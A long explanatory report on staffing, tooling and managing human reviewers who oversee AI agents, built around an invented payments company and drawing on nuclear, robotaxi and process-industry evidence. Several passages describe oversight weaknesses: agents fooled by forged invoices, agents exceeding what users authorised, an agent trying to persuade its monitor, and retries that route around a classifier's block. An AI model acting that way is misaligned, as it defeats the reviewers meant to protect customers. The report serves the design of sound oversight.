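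| Factor | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Ordinary: the 30-minute hold leaves enough time to check | 1 |
| Stress | High: a long queue and a bonus for speed | 2 |
| Experience and training | Low: nobody told the reviewer that the agents now copy account numbers from invoices | 10 |
| Interface | Poor: the reviewer has to open another page to check the account number | 10 |
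| Complexity, procedures, fitness for duty, work processes | Ordinary | 1 |

Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. For example, the engineers' failure to pass on their release notes could also count as a poor work process, but the table already includes it under training.

The multipliers combine to 200, and 200 × 0.01 is 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases:

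error probability = (0.01 × 200) ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67.

This is the same as multiplying the odds of an error by 200. The chance of pressing the wrong button adds almost nothing, so the reviewer would miss about 67% of payments like this one. If all nine harmful flags were like this, the team would stop 3 a day. If the company put the account number and its origin on the main screen, the interface would become ordinary and the combined multiplier would fall to 20. The error probability would then be 0.2, which matches the 80% detection rate and the 7.2 actions stopped.

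The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Whaley and colleagues consider stress ordinary if the situation is expected, so another analyst could reasonably rate the stress here as ordinary because a long queue is a normal part of this job. That change alone would cut the estimate from 67% to 50%.

SPAR-H also has rules for dependence, which exists when one failure makes another more likely. Whaley and colleagues trace it to a shared mindset, such as an uncorrected misunderstanding of the situation. Suppose the company fixes the screen and has a second reviewer check every payment that the first releases. If each misses 20% and their errors are unrelated, the pair will miss 4%. But if neither has heard about the update, and the second knows that a trusted colleague has already approved the payment, an analyst might rate their dependence as "high". Under the method's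 formula, the second reviewer would then miss 60% of what the first missed, and the pair would miss 12%. Information that only the second reviewer sees, such as a call to the customer, could correct the shared mistake.

A majority vote among several reviewers can miss more harmful actions than a single reviewer would. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling labellers' judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where 10% of cases were positive, because individuals there already missed more than half of the positive cases. If three people each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will miss 95%. Letting any one of them block a command would reduce misses to 64%, but would also block every harmless command that any of them wrongly rejected.

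### Why the nuclear figures do not carry over

If we applied SPAR-H's ordinary error rate of 1.1% to the invented team, we would expect it to stop 8.9 harmful actions a day. Whaley and colleagues expect typical error probabilities for operators responding to an event to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command 86.4% of the time. Better training alone may not close a gap that wide, because the testers' job differs from the operators' in other ways.

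Nuclear operators work in supervised crews who practise their procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), which reviews the psychology behind a newer family of methods, concentrated on research about highly trained people like these rather than novices. Human reliability estimates usually concern a real problem that is already under way, whereas 221 of every 222 flags an AI reviewer sees are false alarms. None of SPAR-H's eight factors directly covers how rare the harmful cases are. "Fitness for duty" includes boredom, and Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, but that drop has more to do with how long someone has been monitoring than with rarity.

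The method also gives a single probability of failure, but a reviewer can fail either by releasing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one, and can reduce one error by making more of the other. Reactor faults aren't disguised, whereas a fraudster who plants a false invoice is trying to get past the reviewer. And AI agents change too often for analysts to build up the kind of experience with them that they have with reactors.

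Newer methods address some of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. An analyst could use it to distinguish a reviewer who never noticed the account number from one who noticed it and thought it normal. But its figures were also produced for the nuclear industry, and the commission has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines factors into an error probability.

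The invented company can still use SPAR-H to compare designs. The estimate that a better screen would cut misses from 67% to 20% is unreliable as a forecast, but it is a good reason to test the screen before buying something more expensive. To measure the miss rate, the company needs seeded tests, in which it places known harmful cases among the real ones. Until it has those results, it should treat 80% detection as a target and plan for the possibility that reviewers detect only 13.6%. At that rate, nearly nine harmful actions a day would take effect. If the company could not accept such losses, it should restrict what the agents can do before it relies on its reviewers.

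## Setting the size of the team and planning for surges

Reviewers can catch a harmful action only if they have time to read the flag. The invented company therefore has to work out how many reviewers it needs on an ordinary day and what will happen when the agents go wrong and flags pile up.

### An ordinary day

If a reviewer needs four minutes per flag on average, the day's 2,000 flags take about 133 hours. If a shift includes five hours of reviewing, with the rest going to breaks, training and handovers, the company needs 27 shifts a day. Spread over 24 hours, the work would keep 5.6 people busy at any moment, so six reviewers on duty might seem enough.

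But six would be busy 93% of the time, and flags arrive at random. When several come in together, the reviewers have little spare time to catch up, so a queue forms and is slow to clear. Erlang C, a formula that call centres use to plan staffing, gives the expected wait. It needs the number of reviewers, N, and the load, a, which is the number of flags per hour (83.3) times the hours each one takes (4/60), or 5.56. The chance that a flag has to wait is

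P(wait) = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W), where W = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a).

The average wait in hours is P(wait) divided by the team's spare capacity, which is the number of flags it can clear in an hour minus the number that arrive. Six reviewers who can each clear 15 flags an hour can clear 90 together, and 83.3 arrive, so the spare capacity is 6.7 flags an hour. P(wait) for a team of six is 0.80, so the average wait is 0.12 hours, or about 7 minutes.

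| Reviewers on duty | Time spent busy | Average wait | Flags that wait over 26 minutes | Shifts needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93% | 7 minutes | About 90 a day | 29 |
| 7 | 79% | 1.3 minutes | About one every two weeks | 34 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.4 minutes | Practically none | 39 |

When a flag has already waited 26 minutes, the reviewer has only four minutes left before the 30-minute limit in the task statement. A team of six reviewers would therefore run short of time on about 90 flags a day, even though the average wait seems acceptable.

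A small team is also vulnerable to small changes in the work. If six reviewers spent an extra 20 seconds per flag reading the customer's request, flags would arrive slightly faster than the team could review them, and the queue would keep growing. If a new version of the agents produced flags that took five minutes each to review, the average wait would eventually reach about an hour and a half with seven reviewers, but only three minutes with eight.

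Eight reviewers on duty is therefore the safer number when the AI system changes every few weeks. Filling eight seats round the clock takes 39 shifts a day, or at least 55 employees working five shifts a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A manager under pressure to cut costs will notice that these reviewers are idle 31% of the time.

Erlang C assumes that flags arrive at a steady average rate, but invoices probably come in mostly during office hours. If all 2,000 flags came within 12 hours, the company would need at least 12 reviewers during that time. The formula also assumes that one flag does not make another more likely, which is false when many agents go wrong together.

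### When the flags double

Suppose the number of flags doubles for three hours. About 167 arrive each hour and eight reviewers clear 120, so 140 are waiting when the surge ends. When the flags return to their normal rate, the team can clear 37 more an hour than arrive, and the backlog takes almost four hours to clear. A flag that arrives at the end of the surge waits 70 minutes. If the reviewers take flags in the order they arrive, about 500 will miss the 30-minute limit.

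Under the task statement, late flags go to the duty manager, which works for an occasional difficult case. In a surge, this would only create a second queue, because one person can clear just 15 flags an hour. The duty manager should instead find out what the flags have in common and, if necessary, halt that type of action.

If flags were independent, the hourly number would typically vary by about nine either way, and a doubling would almost never happen by chance. Flags on the work of a thousand human clerks would be close to independent, because clerks make different mistakes on different days. But the agents are copies of one model, so if an update makes one copy misread a common invoice format, all of them will start misreading it at about the same time. A fraudster who finds wording that fools one agent can send it to hundreds of customers. An update to the monitor could also cause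 a surge, by making it flag something harmless that every agent does.

If the agents themselves cause a surge, it may contain more harmful actions than usual, just when reviewers have the least time to check each action.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already have a few people supporting many copies of one AI system. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask a remote assistant for advice when a situation is unclear. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October and that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure. At the February ratio,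 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 assistants on duty.

Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and other companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's assistants work as a shared pool. Each request typically takes seconds, and the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city and time of day, and expects requests per mile to keep falling. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. With shifts that long, the invented company could fill its eight seats with 26 shifts a day instead of 39, but reviewers would probably miss more by the end of each shift.

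Outsiders cannot check whether these companies have enough staff. All seven that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report also found no federal standards for the work.

A power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how such a system can fail. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections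 waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. Several reports misstated this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The county's transportation authority said that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes (SFCTA, 2026). The surge also overwhelmed the company's phone line for emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

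Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it acknowledged that it now had to adapt them to its current scale. A rule for when to ask a person can work well for years in a small fleet, then produce hundreds of similar requests in one evening. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

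Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. An oversight team could have a similar problem if one faulty invoice format produced 50 flags and eight reviewers each handled a few without seeing the pattern. The screen should group similar flags so that a reviewer can deal with them together.

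Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there don't have to send requests about dark traffic signals, its director of product management told Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This addresses the bottleneck directly, but it means relying more on the cars' own decisions in unusual conditions. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents too, but gave city supervisors no numbers.

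The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after commission staff asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo cars had stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July, but The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) describes gridlock and flat batteries, not a backlog of requests. After the stalls, the city's mayor asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for major events before deploying, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Oversight teams should have to pass a similar test, because a team that meets its time limit every ordinary day can still be unprepared for a surge.

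The ratio of one assistant to 43 cars does not apply to oversight teams. A car requests help when it detects a situation it can't handle confidently, but an agent that has accepted a forged invoice has detected no problem to report. Reviewers also have to check for deception, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

### Keeping up by reading less

Work can also outgrow a team gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, output per developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each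 reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company kept up mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. It seems that reviewers could not carefully review any more pull requests than before, so they simply approved the extra ones.

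The study did not find that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Code review also differs from looking for harmful actions, because a missed bug may be found and fixed later, while a completed payment may be impossible to recover.

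The finding exposes a weakness in the staffing calculation, which assumes reviewers take four minutes per flag however long the queue is. If the eight reviewers cut their time to just under three minutes during the surge, the backlog would almost disappear. In the daily report, the team would appear to have coped well, even though its members had skipped more than a quarter of their usual checking. The company should therefore track the time per flag as well as the length of the queue, and treat a sudden fall in that time as a warning.

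### What to do when there are too many flags

The company could handle some surges by keeping extra reviewers on call. If four more started work within an hour of the flags doubling, the backlog would stay below 50 and almost every flag would meet the time limit. But this works only for modest surges. If flags rose tenfold, the company would need 56 reviewers at once, and an on-call list is unlikely to provide that many.

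**Sampling.** The team could read some flags and release the rest. During the surge it has time for 72%, so choosing at random would release 28% of the harmful flags unread. Skipping only kinds of flag with a good record would be safer, but establishing that record takes a long time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q audits without an error before skipping review, where q is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. If the company would accept one harmful action in 1,000, it needs 3,000 clean audits. For a kind of flag that appears 100 times a day, that takes a month, by which time the AI system may have changed. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, the company needs 3,750 clean audits, and if they catch 13.6%, the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, it needs about 22,000.

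Misplaced trust lets errors through review. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the prompt gave the error rate for the drafter of a set of briefs as 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

Cutting the agents' activity by 28% would reduce the flags by 47 an hour, to the 120 that the reviewers can clear. But it would also delay more than 11,000 actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless. Slowing or halting only the type of action causing the surge would disrupt customers much less, provided someone can identify it quickly.

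**Automatic holds.** The invented system already holds every flagged action, which is the safest default for payments and mainly delays customers. But waiting is not always safe. The cars in San Francisco waited for an answer as designed, and some were in the way of other traffic. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. The company needs to check what each kind of action blocks while it is held, since a held message might contain a customer's reply to an urgent deadline.

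A second AI model could clear some flags before a reviewer sees them. Suppose it cleared half of the false alarms but also released one of the nine harmful actions. Reviewers would have about 1,000 flags a day instead of 2,000, but they would need to catch 90% of the remaining eight harmful actions to stop as many as when they caught 80% of all nine. The lighter load might make this possible, but the second model is likely to release the cases that people also find hardest. It could also fail in the same surge if it is a copy of the model behind the agents.

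He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The invented company could go further and write a surge plan for the duty manager. When more than 120 flags have arrived in the past hour, the manager calls in the extra reviewers and an engineer. If the flags share a cause, the manager halts that type of action. All other flagged actions stay on hold until a reviewer has read them. If the rate of flags doubled, the count would pass 120 after about 26 minutes, roughly 40 minutes before the queue became too long to clear within the time limit. The company should recalculate the threshold whenever a new version changes the usual number of flags or the time they take to review.

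## Designing screens, alerts, shifts and training for reviewers

Even a team with enough reviewers will miss harmful actions if the screen hides what they need to know or the job wears down their judgement. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more its human operator may matter. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for months may have become a beginner. Operators also usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual.

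Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation, because they have to check a machine that does the job better than they do. Green later raised the same objection. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable overall. Keeping a log does not help much, because operators can copy down figures without taking them in. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review by a retired staff member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, found the same problems unresolved.

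Operators also need situation awareness, which means noticing what matters around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They then kept one picture up to date all shift. A reviewer of AI agents has a harder start, because the next flag may concern a different customer and the reviewer has to build a new picture in about four minutes. But reviewers only have to block a bad payment, so they do not need the fine manual control that operators lose.

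### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that supervising AI agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. It is a position paper with no new data, so its argument depends on the research it cites.

Some of that research shows people accepting a machine's wrong suggestions. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In early evidence from brain recordings, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity. Developers have also complained publicly that approving an agent's steps is mind-numbing.

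Most of these people were using AI to do their own work, so they handed over thinking they would otherwise have done, whereas a payment reviewer never did the agent's job. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people check AI poorly than for the claim that checking wears them down.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Nobody has measured this loop, but it is a good reason not to train agents on reviewers' decisions without independently checking those decisions.

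They answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is their weakest reply, because it relies partly on self-reports and the essay study, which do not show that professional reviewers suffer lasting harm.

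Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but note that people rarely read explanations closely and that no screen can remove the fatigue of a long session. They disagree with those who expect well-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Nobody has demonstrated such AI, they argue, and training on human ratings will not produce it reliably because people prefer fluent, agreeable output.

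### How much to review at once

A reviewer can judge a single action, a plan or a finished result.

| Unit | What the reviewer has to know | Best use in the invented deployment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | The situation now | Payments and messages, which may be impossible to take back | Hides how actions combine |
| Plan | What could happen later, and how the agent will respond | Long jobs, such as moving a customer's records to a new system | The agent may depart from the plan or meet something unexpected |
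| Finished result | What changed, and what the result should look like | Record edits that a backup can reverse | Any harm has already happened |

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that giving instructions in advance requires "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine what the machine might encounter. In their example, someone plans a drone's route over a village to avoid its sacred buildings but does not foresee a funeral procession. Likewise, a reviewer could approve a plan to pay a customer's invoices for the month without foreseeing that a forged invoice might arrive the next day.

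Reviewers may pay more attention to plans than to single commands, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often. But reviewing only the plan is dangerous, as the developers who trusted their agents' plans show. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. The invented company should keep reviewing flagged payments one at a time, because it may not get the money back. It could list the agent's other recent payments for that customer beside each flagged payment, so that reviewers can see if a large sum has been split into small transfers.

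### What the screen should show

The reviewer's main question is whether the customer authorised the action. This is hard for software too. In most of the cases examined in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* where the permission classifier let a dangerous action through, it had detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Reviewers may well make the same mistake, so the screen should show both the customer's request and a plain statement of what the action will do.

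Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier did worse on a test set when it could see those messages and the documents the agent had read. A reviewer's screen could leave out the agent's justification for the same reason, although this evidence comes from a classifier rather than human reviewers. The screen should still show where the account number came from, because without such information Anthropic's classifier cannot always distinguish details the agent looked up from those it invented.

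Longer explanations may not help reviewers. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which seven health professionals and an AI agent assigned simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or home. The professionals valued the agent's explanations afterwards but rarely read them during the task, because patients kept arriving. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". A reviewer would probably find a single line saying that the account number differs from the supplier's record more useful than a paragraph about risk. Bainbridge advised against making operators switch between displays within one decision, so this line belongs on the main screen.

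### Judging before seeing the machine's view

Anchoring, an effect related to automation bias, makes people agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own. In the hospital simulation, many of the professionals changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts.

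Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's. The research behind this is about people who take advice from AI, and a reviewer's position is slightly different. The reviewer already knows from the flag that the monitor detected something suspicious, and the monitor may have found facts that the reviewer needs. The company could show those facts from the start but hide the monitor's risk score and any recommendation until the reviewer has decided.

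Recording and comparing a first verdict takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. If each comparison took 30 seconds, including recording the verdict, covering all 2,000 flags would take nearly 17 hours a day. Covering only the 200 largest payments would take less than two hours.

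### How many flags to send

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have numerical limits for alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them from engineering standards and an industry guide.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
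| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than ten alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

Many plants miss these targets. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. Still, when *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) examined 37 operators' consoles in refining and petrochemicals, about a third met the target.

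With eight reviewers on duty, each reviewer in the invented team gets about 1.7 flags every ten minutes, which is above the target but not yet poor. Meeting the target would take 14 reviewers on duty or a cut to about 1,150 flags a day. However, the target is based on an operator needing ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant recover. A reviewer needs about four minutes and doesn't have to wait for a recovery, so the target is probably too strict for reviewers.

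The flood threshold of ten flags in ten minutes is too lenient. If flags doubled, each reviewer would get about 3.5 every ten minutes, which is far below the threshold but more than the 2.5 a reviewer can read in that time. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures to their own work.

The process industries' definition of an alarm may be more useful than their numbers. An alarm should mean that the operator has to do something, and by that standard 1,991 of the 2,000 daily flags should not exist. No monitor could remove them all without missing more harm, but the company can copy "alarm rationalisation", in which a team reviews each kind of alarm and records the reason for it. Engineers often start with "bad actors", the alarms that go off frequently and needlessly. The company could start with the harmless invoice format that produces the most flags. It could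 also limit its "urgent" label to about 5% of flags, or 100 a day, so that the label helps reviewers decide what to read first.

### More than two buttons

A screen's layout can affect how reviewers understand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 computer science students and psychology researchers who had graded tests before. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything and later agreed that this was inefficient. Some felt bored, frustrated or useless. One blamed the layout, which looked like the exams they used to grade.

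The groups then designed their own screens on paper. Two of them removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and some participants wanted to send answers back for the AI to grade again. All the groups added ways to sort the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones, such as those from students just below the pass mark.

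The researchers did not test whether these screens helped anyone find more errors, and grading is not urgent. The invented team cannot remove its "release" button, because every held payment needs a decision. But a reviewer with only "release" and "block" has to guess when in doubt. Four more buttons would help:

- **Ask the customer** keeps the payment on hold and sends a question through a channel that the agent does not control.
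- **Ask a colleague** shows a second reviewer the facts without the first reviewer's opinion.
- **Suspend the agent** stops its other work as well as this payment.
- **Report a pattern** sends the flag and any similar ones to an engineer.

The last of these allows for suspicions that no procedure covers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists for treating variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it.

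A button that returns the action to the agent to try another way is riskier. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer way. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This suits coding, where another route to the same goal is often legitimate, but an agent that found another way to pay a forged invoice would do the same harm.

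Workshop participants also wanted contact with one another. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for strange answers, and a shared list of odd flags would be an easy way for reviewers to learn from their colleagues. Others wanted the AI to look and talk like a colleague, but the researchers warn that this could bias the people overseeing it.

### A team design pattern for supervision

The Delft method has two kinds of design pattern. According to TU Delft's *Design Patterns*, a team design pattern describes behaviour for effective teamwork. An interaction design pattern covers how people and machines exchange information and control in a particular situation.

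van der Waa and colleagues tried three team patterns in their hospital simulation. In decision support, the agent advised and the professional decided. In dynamic task allocation, the agent passed on moral dilemmas, such as two patients who needed the last bed, and handled the other patients itself. In supervised autonomy, the agent decided everything while the professional watched and could not overrule it.

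Five of the seven professionals ranked decision support first. With dynamic task allocation, most struggled to keep track, partly because the agent's decisions used up beds they needed for their own patients. Under supervised autonomy, they felt little control and the least responsibility. Everyone tried the patterns in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to give anyone on an oversight team a job that consists only of watching.

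van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, developed a pattern called conditional execution for fleets of uncrewed naval boats. The operator controls critical actions before they happen, while routine ones go ahead and the operator can override them afterwards where possible. The table adapts the pattern to the invented deployment.

| Part | Invented deployment |
|---|---|
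| Problem | Reviewers cannot approve a million actions a day, but nobody can undo some of them |
| Approval first | The system holds every flagged action until a reviewer releases it |
| Automatic, with later correction | Unflagged actions go ahead, and engineers can restore a damaged record from a backup |
| Always needs approval | Any change to a supplier's account number, even if the monitor does not flag it |
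| What the reviewer needs | Training in which actions wait for approval, and a screen that marks each action as "waiting for you" or "already done" |
| Claim: benefit | A reviewer sees every changed account number before an agent can send money to it |
| Claim: cost | More reviewing, and a risk that people assume someone checked an action that went ahead automatically |

The work domain analysis showed that an agent could redirect money by editing a supplier's record, and the row on account numbers closes that gap. If agents changed 100 account numbers a day, checking them all would take less than seven hours.

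The company should not copy the naval rule that a critical action goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it before a visible countdown ends. That rule may make sense when waiting is dangerous, but an unauthorised payment should never go out because a reviewer was too busy to veto it.

van Tuijn and colleagues warn of "mode confusion", in which people lose track of whether they or the machine are in control. Two naval experts tried interfaces with a fixed level of automation, and two others tried a mixed version. The researchers list the pattern's status as "concept", so the company should test the claims in the table before relying on them.

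### Shifts, rotation and practice

The evidence on working hours comes mostly from other kinds of work. Mackworth's watchers got worse after half an hour, but reviewers can probably work longer because they have to read and decide on every flag. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, but that experiment did not test whether breaks help.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. They cite research for each measure but did not test any on people who oversee AI agents. The invented company could split each shift's five hours of reviewing into one-hour blocks. Between blocks, reviewers could phone customers or study past cases with an engineer. The company could use seeded tests to check whether detection falls within a block, then change the block length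 if needed.

Shifts should also overlap. If each reviewer spent 15 minutes with the outgoing team, as the plant operators did by choice, the overlaps would take about ten hours a day across the 39 shifts. The outgoing reviewers could say which flags are still waiting for a customer's answer and what has looked odd that day. Staggering the changeovers would avoid replacing all eight people at once.

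To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Reviewers could similarly spend half an hour searching a set of invoices and customer requests for a fraud that the trainer has hidden, without flags or risk scores. The trainer should tell them the answer straight away, because they seldom find out whether they were right to release a real flag.

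The trainer should also include frauds the reviewers have never seen. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, but Bainbridge thought people could learn general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge also saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then depending on their intelligence. This advice comes from process plants and aviation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar unaided practice for people who oversee AI agents, but nobody has tested whether it improves their detection.

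### Leaving routine approvals to software

If people approve nearly everything, software could take over the easy approvals and leave them the hard ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts before it introduced a classifier to check agents' actions. Claude Code's automatic mode lets an agent read and search files without any check. It also allows edits inside the project, because programmers can review and reverse them. Most other actions go to the classifier.

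In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The invented company could let software release flagged payments that match the customer's request and go to an account the customer has confirmed. Suppose this removed 1,000 false alarms a day without releasing any harmful actions. About one flag in 111 would then be real, instead of one in 222, and reviewers could spend twice as long on each. The extra time should help them, and so should the higher share of real flags, since people become reluctant to report a target they rarely see.

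Bainbridge objected that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Reviewers who no longer see ordinary payments may lose their sense of what is normal. The first reviewers might cope because they used to process invoices by hand, but later recruits would lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

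This is a good reason to protect practice time, but a weak one for keeping all the routine flags. Releasing hundreds of harmless payments teaches reviewers little about fraud, especially if nobody tells them when they were wrong. Removing 1,000 flags would save about 67 hours of reviewing a day, and an extra half hour of practice in every shift would use less than 20 of those hours. The company could also leave 50 randomly chosen routine flags in the queue each day, so that reviewers keep seeing ordinary business and have some chance of catching the software's mistakes. It should count practice time as part of the staffing requirement, because a manager who sees it as spare capacity will probably cancel it in the first busy week.

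## Finding weaknesses in management, incentives and reporting

Good screens and sensible shifts will not last if the managers who pay for them conclude that nothing ever goes wrong. After a long quiet period, an oversight team is especially vulnerable to the illusion of safety that Cappelli and colleagues described, because a missed fraud is harder to notice than a damaged reactor.

### Why a quiet period proves so little

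Suppose the invented company has a loss serious enough to reach the chief executive about once every two years when its oversight team works well, and about once a year when the team has deteriorated. If these losses occur at random, the chance of a year without one is e^−0.5, or 61%, with the good team and e^−1, or 37%, with the deteriorated team. A chief executive who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the team had deteriorated should still think the chance is 47% after three months without such a loss, and 38% after a year. Even with an average of three serious losses a year, about one year in 20 would have none.

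The daily figures can mislead managers further because reviewers who miss more harmful actions also block fewer. If customers don't report the losses, the drop in blocked actions looks like a drop in attempted fraud, and the head of operations has what seems like a good reason to employ fewer reviewers.

In 2006 a Nimrod, an RAF surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) criticised the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

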